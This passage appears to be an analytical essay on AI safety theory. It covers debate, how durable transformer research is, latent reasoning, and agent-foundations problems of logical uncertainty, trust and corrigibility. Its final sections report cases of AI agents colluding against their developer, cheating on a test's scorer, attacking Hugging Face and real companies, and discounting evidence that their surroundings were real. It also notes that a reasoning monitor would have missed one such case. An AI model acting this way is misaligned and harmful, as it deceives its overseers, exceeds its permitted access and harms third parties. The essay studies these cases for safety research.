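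A safety case built around honesty can also miss dangers that don't involve lying. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* argues that debaters can follow the rules and answer honestly while disclosing information they shouldn't. A developer could prove that nearly every answer was correct without noticing these disclosures.

UK AISI agrees that some of the resulting ideas should be useful outside debate, and many seem to be. Any method that trains a model on human judgements has to handle systematic errors in those judgements, and a guarantee that allows a small error rate has to account for a model that chooses which errors to make. Obfuscated arguments also affect amplification, a related proposal in which people and AI systems divide a hard question into easier ones. The work on stability is more closely tied to debate, and would lose much of its value if developers never used debate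 or a similar method.

The assumption that a few errors can't do much harm is a more serious limitation than the choice of debate. Buhl and colleagues accept that it probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They suggest that a developer could have a model propose many actions and check them before it carries any out. This could reduce the harm from occasional errors, but they don't think it would be enough by itself. A model that knew which bad actions the checks would miss could include one in every set it proposed.

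## Whether theory about transformers survives a change of paradigm

A theorem in a safety case has to cover the system the developer built. Theory takes years, and in that time developers may switch to an architecture or training method that the theorem doesn't cover. A paradigm change is a switch large enough to make results about earlier systems doubtful. How much of the theory would still apply after one depends on what each result assumes.

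### What a result assumes

A result is durable if its assumptions are likely to stay true. The table gives five levels, from assumptions about a single model to assumptions about any agent.

| What the result assumes | Example | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| One model's weights | A single attention head in one model is essential for answering multiple-choice questions | Retraining the model or replacing it |
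| The transformer architecture | A transformer's depth limits how long it can keep track of a changing situation | The right kind of feedback connections |
| Gradient-based training | Networks learn a general rule by merging internal states that call for the same response | A training method that doesn't adjust weights in small steps |
| Any learner | On some problems, k wrong verdicts in debates cause about dk mistakes | Learning from something other than those verdicts |
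| Any agent | The choices of an agent that is good at long chains of goals reveal the rules of its world | An AI that can only pursue one-step goals |

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B until about 4 billion parameters were left. The smaller model still scored 66% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. When they switched off one attention head, the score fell to 25%, the level of random guessing. This is a precise fact about one network, and there is no reason to expect the head in the same position in another network to do the same job.

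*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that each time a transformer updates its record of the current situation, it has to store the new version in a higher layer, so it eventually runs out of layers. A recurrent model avoids this by feeding its previous state back in, s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t)), where x(t) is the new input. But the result would still hold for some kinds of feedback. The most popular form of recurrence can't track states either, and running a transformer's layers several times only raises the limit on the number of updates.

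A result's place on the scale can be hard to judge, because a theory with general assumptions can still depend on architecture. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) is an example. It studies recurrent networks that read a stream of bits and learn to report whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The networks first represent different sequences separately, then merge the representations of sequences that can be treated alike. The paper's theory of this merging assumes little more than that the computations are smooth and flexible, and it also held with a different activation function. In transformers, however, a similar merging appeared only in the attention matrix, which records how much each token draws on earlier ones, and not in the hidden states.

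The last two examples, from Lechner and colleagues and from Richens and colleagues, don't mention neural networks. A new architecture can't make them false, though it could produce a system that doesn't meet their conditions. ARC's matching sampling principle is also meant to hold for every architecture, but it allows a different estimator for each one, and ARC's best estimators so far are for MLPs.

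### The case that little will change

In a 2016 essay, written before transformers existed, Christiano asked what would happen if developers built human-level AI without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AI and put its chance above 10%. His best guess was that it would combine a large neural network that reproduced fast human thinking with simple mechanisms such as memory and attention, and that it would be trained by some form of reinforcement learning.

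He also argued that theorists didn't need to wait for the details. Most alignment proposals depended only weakly on architecture or optimiser. Even if the right proposal were completely different for each architecture, theorists could work on the most likely one. If that architecture had a 50% chance of being the one that mattered, half of their effort would be wasted on average, so waiting to find out could at most double the value of an hour's work. The argument is stronger today, because theorists can study systems that already do much of what Christiano described.

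In 2026 Christiano reread the essay and judged it a good description of the present. He suspects the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI will, if anything, be smaller than those of the past ten years. He thinks a model that hacks into another company to get a reward and one that tries to take over a government could differ only in capability.

Christiano's 2016 forecast has held up impressively for ten years, but it gives more reason to expect theory about large networks and gradient descent to stay relevant than theory about transformers. The forecast succeeded partly because it assumed so little. The transformer was invented and became dominant during those ten years, and another change of that size would fit his description just as well while making results about attention heads obsolete.

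Some evidence suggests that recent progress has not needed much change in the models themselves. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of the public training data and public model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. A recipe includes the architecture, optimiser and learning rate, among other things. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If this also holds for leading models, developers have improved them mostly by using better data.

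The experiments used at most 10^19 operations per model, so they could miss improvements that help only large models. They also covered only published recipes, and companies keep their best ones secret. New data alone could also invalidate some theoretical results. For instance, a theorist who has shown which training examples produce a bias would have to redo the analysis for a new dataset.

### The case that much may change

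Some agent foundations researchers doubt that language models will lead to very capable AI, so they avoid work that would be useful only if they did. One reason to expect a different architecture is that transformers have difficulty tracking states. Another is that even if today's design stopped improving, a company could set thousands of automated researchers to look for a better one.

OpenAI's chief scientist similarly writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and proposes that companies compare their models by how well the models do this. He also published OpenAI's own measurements.

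The measure is log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce major results in mathematics about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical probabilities (geometric means) of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%.

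OpenAI tested the models on a fixed set of its own code kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the released models' scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and a little over five months at the new one.

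The change in speed might not reflect a change in method. Raschka wants to see the same scores plotted against the computing power used in training, because the published chart doesn't show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs. He also mentions more mundane sources of progress, such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. The test consists of code, so a model trained on more code could score better without any new architecture.

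Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve in OpenAI's perplexity chart is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The chart may also fail to correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which can change a model's score even if the model is no better or worse.

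The data are good evidence that pretraining began to improve faster in 2026, but only weak evidence about whether transformers will last. Pachocki's forecast is more relevant to that question, since fundamental advances could include new architectures or training methods. They may not, but theorists who expect AI to transform AI research within two years can't also assume that the methods of 2026 will still be in use afterward.

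### Do features carry over?

Researchers can already compare transformers with state-space models to test how well findings survive a change of architecture. A transformer can access every earlier token, whereas a state-space model keeps a running summary of fixed size. Developers train both by gradient descent, so the comparison mostly tests results at the second level of the scale.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a transformer from the Pythia family with Mamba, a state-space model of about the same size trained on the same data. They used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that redescribe a model's activations as a few active "features", each ideally with a single meaning. For each transformer feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity tracked it most closely over a million tokens.

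The average correlation was 0.74. It was 0.76 between the transformer and a second copy trained from a different random start, and only 0.81 between two autoencoders trained on the same transformer. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than retraining the same architecture did. Individual neurons, by contrast, showed almost no match between the two models.

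Simple features, such as those for punctuation marks, matched best. Features for more complex ideas usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Complex features also matched less well between the two transformers, so the difference in architecture isn't the only reason for the weaker matches. But safety researchers care most about complex features, since a model's plan to deceive someone is unlikely to be a simple feature.

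Later studies disagree sharply. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with one in a small transformer. They measured alignment by dividing the number of tokens on which both features are active by the number on which at least one is. They counted anything above 0.35 as aligned, and the highest value was 0.41, so even in the best-matched pair, most tokens that activated either feature did not activate both. They also chose the cut-off after seeing the results and did not compare them with random pairs, so the 99.98% figure is very weak evidence of alignment.

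*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports almost the opposite, that only 5% of features transfer between Mamba and a transformer. Activation similarity was 0.78, but functional similarity was only 0.23. Two features can be active at the same time and still have different functions, which is a good reason not to rely on correlations alone, including the 0.74. A developer who wants to stop a model from doing something needs to know what its features do, and the evidence that function carries over between architectures is much weaker than the evidence that activations do.

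### Do mechanisms carry over?

Retrieval is the best-studied mechanism. In a simple test, a model reads pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" followed by "C", and should answer "3". In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on longer lists like this. The best transformers gave the right answer a probability of 100%, and the best Mamba model 90%.

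To find out how the models did it, the researchers corrupted the first "C", which made the answer unrecoverable. They then copied activations from the original run back into the model, one position at a time. In the transformer, restoring the activations at "3" recovered the answer. One layer had stored the link between "C" and "3" at that position, and a later layer retrieved it. This is the induction mechanism found in many transformers. In Mamba, restoring that position had no effect, because a single layer did almost all of the computation and wrote the result at the final "C".

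Mamba couldn't learn the task without its short convolution, a small component that mixes information from neighbouring tokens. On a harder task, in which the linked items could be far apart, Mamba without the convolution learned a two-layer mechanism like the transformer's. The learned mechanism therefore depends on the task as well as the architecture.

Wang and colleagues had also found that Mamba uses its convolution to combine neighbouring tokens, but they concluded that the two architectures implement the same induction algorithm. The main difference they saw was that Mamba stores the information one token later. The two studies partly disagree about what counts as the same mechanism. The position may not matter for a general account of how models copy text, but a monitor that reads a particular activation could fail if it is off by one token.

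Bick and colleagues found the same two-part mechanism in ordinary transformer and state-space language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One head gathers a segment of the text into a single token, and another combines these summaries to pick out what the model needs. The state-space models did this less sharply and needed more heads. The researchers reached a different conclusion from Arora and colleagues, which they attribute to the earlier team's use of artificial tasks and models with at most three layers. This seems plausible, although one of the two state-space models Bick and colleagues studied had learned by imitating a transformer, which could make it unusually similar to one.

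They also examined a hybrid, a state-space model with a few attention layers, and found that it left the combining step to attention. If companies move to hybrids before they abandon transformers, some theory about attention will remain useful for a while, and theorists will have time to see which parts are failing.

Overall, broad descriptions of what a network does have carried over better than details of where and how it does it. In a new architecture, a researcher could reuse the idea of a retrieval mechanism and the experiments for finding it, but would have to locate the mechanism again.

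### Models that reason without readable text

Some changes could harm safety work even if the architecture stayed almost the same. With latent reasoning, for example, each step is a list of numbers that the model feeds back to itself without turning it into words. Developers could then no longer look for misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied two latent reasoning methods, Coconut and CODI, in language models with up to about a billion parameters. Each model took six latent steps before answering. On two sets of logic puzzles, they found that the models almost always gave the same answers with no latent steps, but the steps did matter on arithmetic problems.

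The researchers then translated each arithmetic step into the ten words or numbers it most resembled. One problem asked how long someone spent on three ten-minute crosswords and eight five-minute sudokus. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 appeared in order, matching the expected calculation. Across the models, they could recover a full expected solution in 65–93% of the problems the model got right. With a second method that didn't require knowing the solution in advance, they could find and check the reasoning for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

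This is encouraging, but the models had learned from worked solutions, so it isn't surprising that they followed similar steps. A model trained only on whether its answers were right might develop steps that nobody would recognise. The method also works worst on wrong answers, which safety researchers most need to understand.

Other studies disagree. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) concludes that Coconut's latent steps are mainly placeholders with little interpretable content, and that altering them has little effect. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) finds meaningful latent steps in models with up to 8 billion parameters, and shows that adjusting those steps improves the models' reasoning. Different tasks may explain part of the disagreement, since a step the model doesn't need is unlikely to contain much.

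None of these models is close to the frontier. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's arithmetic tests, the billion-parameter model scored 59% when it wrote out its reasoning and 56% with the better latent method, which used fewer than half as many tokens. If companies adopt latent reasoning to save money, theory about a network's internal states will become more valuable, because developers will no longer have the easier option of reading the model's written reasoning to check what it is doing.

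### Theory that fits everything

Theorists could avoid this problem by assuming nothing about architecture, but a theory that fits every architecture may explain too little about any of them. A developer can't use the theorem about agents, for example, to find out where an agent stores the rules of its world, what it wants or whether it will obey an order to stop. The limit on state tracking is much less general, but a developer can use it to predict a specific weakness in one kind of model.

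Some critics go too far when they regard agent foundations as almost useless for the first very capable AI because so little of it depends on the fact that developers are training language models with reinforcement learning. Researchers need to know what counts as deception before they can find it in a network. A feature that is active whenever a model deceives people might also be active when it reads about a con artist. A definition of deception that applied to any agent would help researchers tell these cases apart in transformers and in whatever replaces them. They would still need to connect the definition to measurements.

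Research on belief states combines general theory with results specific to particular models and architectures. The idea that a good predictor must keep track of the information it has about its source doesn't depend on transformers. The linear map that recovers these belief states is specific to one model, and the unexpected fractal partway through the network comes from attention. If developers abandoned attention, researchers would lose their explanation of that fractal, but they would keep the general idea and could fit new maps. The damage from a paradigm change therefore depends on how quickly theorists can rebuild the parts that no longer apply. A theory that takes a week to refit may be almost as good as one that never needs refitting.

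### How long a result has to last

Durability also matters less the sooner people use a result. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 20% chance that some change will make a result about transformers irrelevant, and only a 2% chance that a more general result will become irrelevant. The transformer result survives t years with probability 0.8^t, and the general one with probability 0.98^t.

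| Years until someone uses the result | Result about transformers | More general result | Advantage of the general result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 7.6 to 1 |

If a developer will use the result within three years, the narrower result is the better choice as long as it would be about twice as useful as the more general one. That seems easy to achieve, since developers can learn so little about particular models from the most general theorems. Over ten years, the narrower result would have to be nearly eight times as useful.

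However, the yearly chance would probably not stay at 20% if AI sped up AI research. If each year brought three years' worth of changes, the narrower result would have only a 51% chance of surviving a single year. People who expect very capable AI soon because AI will automate research therefore can't assume that a result will survive just because the wait is short. Its survival depends more on how much changes before it is used than on how many months pass, and much of that change may come just before the systems that the theory most needs to cover.

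## Which questions of agent foundations remain unanswered

If theorists could fully explain any network that a company trains today, they could answer the questions about subsystem alignment well, at least for a finished network, and the questions about world models in part. They would still know little about which decisions are right or when an agent can trust its successors.

### Uncertainty about logical facts

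ARC's heuristic arguments and the older theory of logical induction both concern calculations that nobody has carried out. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a heuristic estimator as an algorithm G that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns an estimate G(Y | Π). The paper's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, the estimator should guess 4.5 for each, or 90 in total. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. A proof that the next digit is 4 brings it back to 90, and after all twenty proofs the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

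A good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If its estimate is 90 before it receives the proof about √101, its best guess about its next estimate should also be 90, because otherwise it should already have revised the current one. In symbols, G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′) whenever Π′ is part of Π. Nobody has built an estimator that behaves well across mathematics. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) introduced the idea and reported that no existing candidate met its requirements. It left open whether any estimator could accept good heuristic arguments without also accepting spurious ones.

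A logical inductor starts from a theorem prover whose list of proved statements grows every day. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, treat its probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The prices must not let any trader using a reasonably fast algorithm make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

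This requirement has many consequences. Suppose a simple program produces an endless series of true statements whose proofs are very long, and the inductor keeps pricing them too low. A trader could keep profiting by buying each statement and collecting a dollar when it is proved. To prevent this, the inductor must learn to believe such statements long before their proofs arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

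| | Heuristic estimator | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An expression and some arguments about it | A growing list of proved statements |
| Output | An estimate of the expression | Probabilities for statements, revised every day |
| Basis for its beliefs | Structure that an argument points out | Proofs, and patterns in earlier results |
| Guarantee | None for mathematics in general; good accuracy for some random networks | No fast trader can exploit it forever |
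| Main limitation | Somebody has to supply the arguments | It is very slow, and most guarantees hold only in the long run |

Logical inductors and heuristic estimators would respond differently to a surprising pattern. If a fifth of the known digits of π were 7s, a logical inductor would come to predict that about a fifth of later digits are 7s too. A heuristic estimator would keep its estimate for unseen digits at a tenth until somebody gave it a reason for the excess. ARC wants this caution because a deceptive model could also produce a long run of good behaviour, but an agent that has to act can't always wait for an explanation.

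Theory of current systems therefore answers a narrower version of the question. A developer who wants to know how often a network fails can choose the quantity to estimate and supply the explanation. An agent must decide for itself what to think about, and it may need beliefs about its own beliefs. Logical inductors can have such beliefs. Given a sentence that is true only if the inductor's probability for it is below 50%, the inductor settles on a probability close to 50%. But Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't choose what to think about either, and that it may reason badly about what would follow from something impossible, a kind of reasoning the agent in the five-and-ten problem needs.

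Another question in this group is how an agent should reason about a world too large for it to model. Experiments on belief states don't answer this, because the researchers designed the sources themselves. It remains a problem for agendas such as Kosoy's.

### Hidden goals in a trained network

A theory of current AI systems could replace more agent foundations work on subsystem alignment than on any other problem. Demski and Garrabrant asked whether a powerful search might find a program with its own goal. A developer mainly needs to know whether a particular training run has found one. If researchers could explain why a model gives honest answers in training, they could check whether its honesty depends on a belief that it is being trained, and so predict when it would start lying. Resolution argues that a very complete theory of deep learning would make some alignment problems trivial,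 because developers could rule out certain outcomes using only their knowledge of the data and the training process, but it says research is unlikely to get that far.

Even a complete explanation of a network might be unreadable to a person. The Alignment Research Center thinks its explanations may be as incomprehensible as the network itself, so people could use them only through an estimator. A developer could use the estimator to find out how often a model's output will set off a particular detector. To find out whether the model has a goal of its own, the developer would first have to turn that question into a quantity, which requires a definition of a goal. Agent foundations researchers have worked on such definitions for years without agreeing on one.

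### Decisions among copies and predictors

Theory of current AI systems barely addresses decision theory. An explanation of a network would help a developer predict what the network does when it meets a copy of itself, but decision theorists want to know what it should do.

Even if developers can train a model to do whatever they like, they still have to choose what to reward. A company that uses one copy of a model to monitor another doesn't want the two to cooperate against it, but it wants copies to cooperate when they share a large programming task. To train both behaviors, the company needs to know how a policy of cooperating in one setting affects the model's choices in the other.

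*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) discusses a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that has already seen heads gains nothing by paying. Before the flip, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45. Updateless decision theory therefore recommends paying, whereas the two most popular theories recommend refusing.

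Even updateless agents can fail to coordinate with copies of themselves. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again. It receives $10 if it pressed green both times, $5 if it pressed red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will press red with probability q, the expected payoff in dollars is 5q for red and 10(1 − q) for green. Red is therefore the better choice whenever q is above two thirds, so an agent that expects its other self to press red can end up with $5 instead of $10. An agent that chooses its whole policy at once avoids this problem, but no realistic agent can work out every future response in advance.

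Developing better foundations for game theory is one of the new Resolution team's three listed projects, though Gillen gives no details. Learning theorists elsewhere in the organisation could study the narrower question of which stable outcomes ordinary training can reach. That question matters more to someone using debate next year, but answering it would still leave open which of those outcomes developers should want, particularly when the players are copies of each other.

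### Trust in successors

Demski and colleagues also use decision theory to define trust. One agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. When the second agent is the first one's later self, a set of properties "tiles" if the agent does not want to change them over time. The same definition covers several problems of robust delegation. Alignment is partly a question of when people can justifiably trust an AI. Corrigibility requires the AI to trust people, so that it does not want to interfere when they try to change it or switch it off.

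Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem is about an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once. If the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, then any plan in which it rewrites itself is worth the same as another plan that produces the same behaviour without rewriting. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and has no later self to trust.

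They then prove a similar result for an agent that makes its choices one at a time. It trusts its later choices because it knows how it will make them, even if it can't predict what they will be. The proof needs strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one future response, and the agent must expect no coordination failures of the red-and-green kind. It must also know how valuable its best future action will be before it knows which one it is. The researchers compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

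Logical induction might make the agent more realistic, but it doesn't fit easily with updateless decision theory. An updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost arbitrary because it has done very little computation. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to use what it works out later unless it has a good reason not to. Nobody yet knows how to state this rule properly for an agent that learns by computing. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* mentions one limited tiling result by Sam Eisenstat for agents based on logical induction.

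In MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for prospective trainees, Demski also proposes modelling trust with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress by AI. The question is when one should trust the other. This model is closer to the situation of a company that has an AI do its alignment research. But Demski and colleagues say that tiling theorems are a long way from offering significant practical advice.

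Theory of current systems answers only narrow versions of these questions. Researchers can already test whether a model resists shutdown, and they might one day explain why. If the developer keeps training the model, ARC's idea of updating an explanation alongside training might extend that explanation to the next version. The idea would be much harder to use if the model designed a successor by some method other than further training, and Christiano accepts that ARC's methods offer no guarantee about such successors.

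### Goals that outlive their concepts

A successor may also think in different concepts, like the machine that had to fill a room with "caloric" and then learned that caloric doesn't exist. The Resolution team's project on concepts builds on Eisenstat's theory of condensation. *Condensation*, Demski's review of the theory, explains it with the example of an information desk where a clerk answers visitors' questions from notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. The clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag, and the aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

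Suppose questions about fluid mechanics and population dynamics each require 15 pages, and 5 of those pages explain the same differential equations.

| How the desk stores the information | Pages fetched for one subject | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 25 | 25 |
| One notebook per subject, with the equations in both | 15 | 30 |
| A separate notebook for the equations | 15 | 25 |

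The last arrangement is never worse than the others, and it identifies differential equations as a useful concept. Ordinary compression gives no such reward for keeping ideas separate, because its only goal is to shorten the whole file.

Eisenstat proved that if two people organise the same information nearly perfectly, their concepts must approximately correspond. "Perfectly" means that the clerk never fetches more information than the answers contain. If a similar result held for people and AI systems, or for an AI and its successor, researchers might be able to translate a goal from one set of concepts to the other. They could also apply the method to a network's activations to look for meaningful features. Wang and colleagues found similar features in a transformer and Mamba, which suggests that different learners sometimes find the same concepts. Condensation might help explain when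 this happens.

Perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately. The theory also puts no limit on computation, as long as the information is stored compactly. A transformer's computation is strictly limited, so two networks might organise the same information differently because one arrangement is quicker to use. Demski finds the tagging rules artificial and wants people to work through many more examples to see whether the resulting concepts match the intuitive ones.

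### What a system does and what it becomes

Christiano thinks success at ARC would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI. One could go further than he does and argue that most of the general questions don't need answers. If developers can explain each agent they build, and retrain it when the explanation reveals a problem, they don't need a theory of every possible agent.

Gillen wants a theory that would let people ask precise questions about how superintelligent AI will behave after extensive learning, self-modification and interaction with other agents. An explanation of a network describes the system as it is now, so Gillen's argument implies that people could have a perfect explanation on the day of release and still not know what the system will be like a year later.

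Learning is also a computation, so Christiano's side can reply that an explanation could cover both the model and its learning rule, which seems right in principle. But to forecast the result, a developer would also need to know what data the system will learn from. People and other AI systems will produce much of that data, often in reaction to the system itself. According to MATS, Demski thinks intelligent agents make observations harder to generalise because they can undo otherwise reliable patterns. The developer would have to model a world that contains the developer, the AI and everyone responding to both, which is the problem of embedded agency again.

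The two arguments imply different results for a possible experiment. Researchers would explain a model as fully as they could, then forecast how often it would break its rules in three settings: alone on unfamiliar tasks, after several months of further learning, and among a thousand other agents. If Christiano's argument is right, better explanations should improve all three forecasts, and researchers should be able to update them with reasonable effort. If Gillen's is right, the forecasts for the model working alone might become very good while the other two stayed poor.

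Poor forecasts would not show that agent foundations could do better. A general theory would also need facts about the particular system. Its supporters would have to make forecasts of their own, and so far they have no theory that could produce them.

### Agents that coordinated without permission

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI helped each other cheat on a cybersecurity test, despite running in separate closed environments. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of METR and Redwood Research. The agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reason they gave most often was to learn how the test was scored, so that they could get their cheating accepted. Some ended their own runs to gather information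 for what they called the "collective".

The theory of reward hacking fits the agents' interest in the scorer, since a test score is a proxy for doing the task properly. However, its theorems compare the policies of a single agent, so they don't explain why an agent would give up its own chance of success to help others.

One explanation comes from decision theory. A single internal model produced most of the activity, so many of the agents were copies of each other. Suppose there are 50 copies, each with a 20% chance of passing. If one gives up its own chance and the information raises the chances of the other 49 by two percentage points each, the group loses 0.20 expected passes and gains 0.98. A copy that cares only about its own score should still refuse, but one that chooses a policy for all the copies should agree, for much the same reason that an updateless agent pays after the coin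 lands heads. If this explanation is right, the reasoning that makes an agent trust its other selves could also help copies coordinate against their developer.

There are simpler explanations, though, since a person might make the same sacrifice for a team without any special decision theory. Greenblatt also notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using such message boards in training since May, so training may have rewarded the habit. In that case, a theory of how training data shape behaviour would have been more useful than a theory of rational choice. Agent foundations researchers had studied the right question, whether copies should act as one, but OpenAI could not have used any of the theories to calculate how likely the episode was.

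The case gives some support to Gillen's argument, because an explanation of one agent working alone might have missed what it would do after reading messages from hundreds of others. ARC could fairly answer that a good explanation should also cover those messages, as another kind of input.

### Models that discounted the evidence

The second case involved no coordination. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic found two recurring faults, recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let the models continue the task.

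The most worrying model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence without the earlier context, they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. When researchers edited the record to make the simulation less believable, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise.

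Work on logical uncertainty provides a standard for judging biased reasoning of this kind. Christiano and colleagues argue that an estimator's errors should be unrelated to its other estimates. They were writing about mathematics, but the idea also applies here. Suppose half of a set of environments are real, but a model gives a 10% chance that an environment is real whenever that would oblige it to stop. Its probabilities in those cases are too low by 40 percentage points on average, and anyone who knows the model's goal can predict the direction of the error. A trader could profit from this error, just as it could from the errors of a bad logical inductor.

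This standard would help a developer measure the fault, but not find its cause. It also applies to what a model believes, which may differ from what it writes. Anthropic's interpretability work found weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. A reliable way to read that state would have been very useful, and researchers on belief states are trying to develop one. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

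Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in training, but it found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Its tests before release had not revealed a problem this severe, partly because none had combined mixed evidence about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Each failure involved a single model over a run of 10 to 34 hours, so there were no successors or groups of agents to explain. A good theory of the trained network might have been enough, which supports Christiano's view.

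### Teams, tacit knowledge and careful definitions

If agent foundations shrinks further, it will leave questions unanswered and also lose tacit knowledge about how to choose problems, much of which never appears in papers. Resolution says that people acquire this knowledge through long experience and intensive mentorship, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Current AI models still lack some of this judgement, so a company can't simply recover it later by buying computing power.

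Few people hold this knowledge. Garrabrant helped create logical induction, Eisenstat created condensation, and Demski leads the work on trust. All three are on Resolution's new five-person team. An appendix to *Understanding Trust* describes Eisenstat's then-unpublished modification of logical induction, which Demski and colleagues hope to use in a better tiling theorem. If such a team broke up, a later group could read its papers but might not know which attempts had failed or why the team chose one definition over another.

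Training new people also takes time. At its launch, Resolution did not plan to recruit researchers who needed substantial mentorship, and it acknowledged that it might reduce their opportunities by hiring experienced people away from other groups. Gillen's team does plan to take interns and junior researchers later, which should help if enough time remains.

The field could also lose the habit of asking what a word means before relying on it. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said. Anthropic corrected this with experiments and needed no theory of agents, but researchers who had spent years asking what it means for a machine to believe something might have questioned those claims in July.
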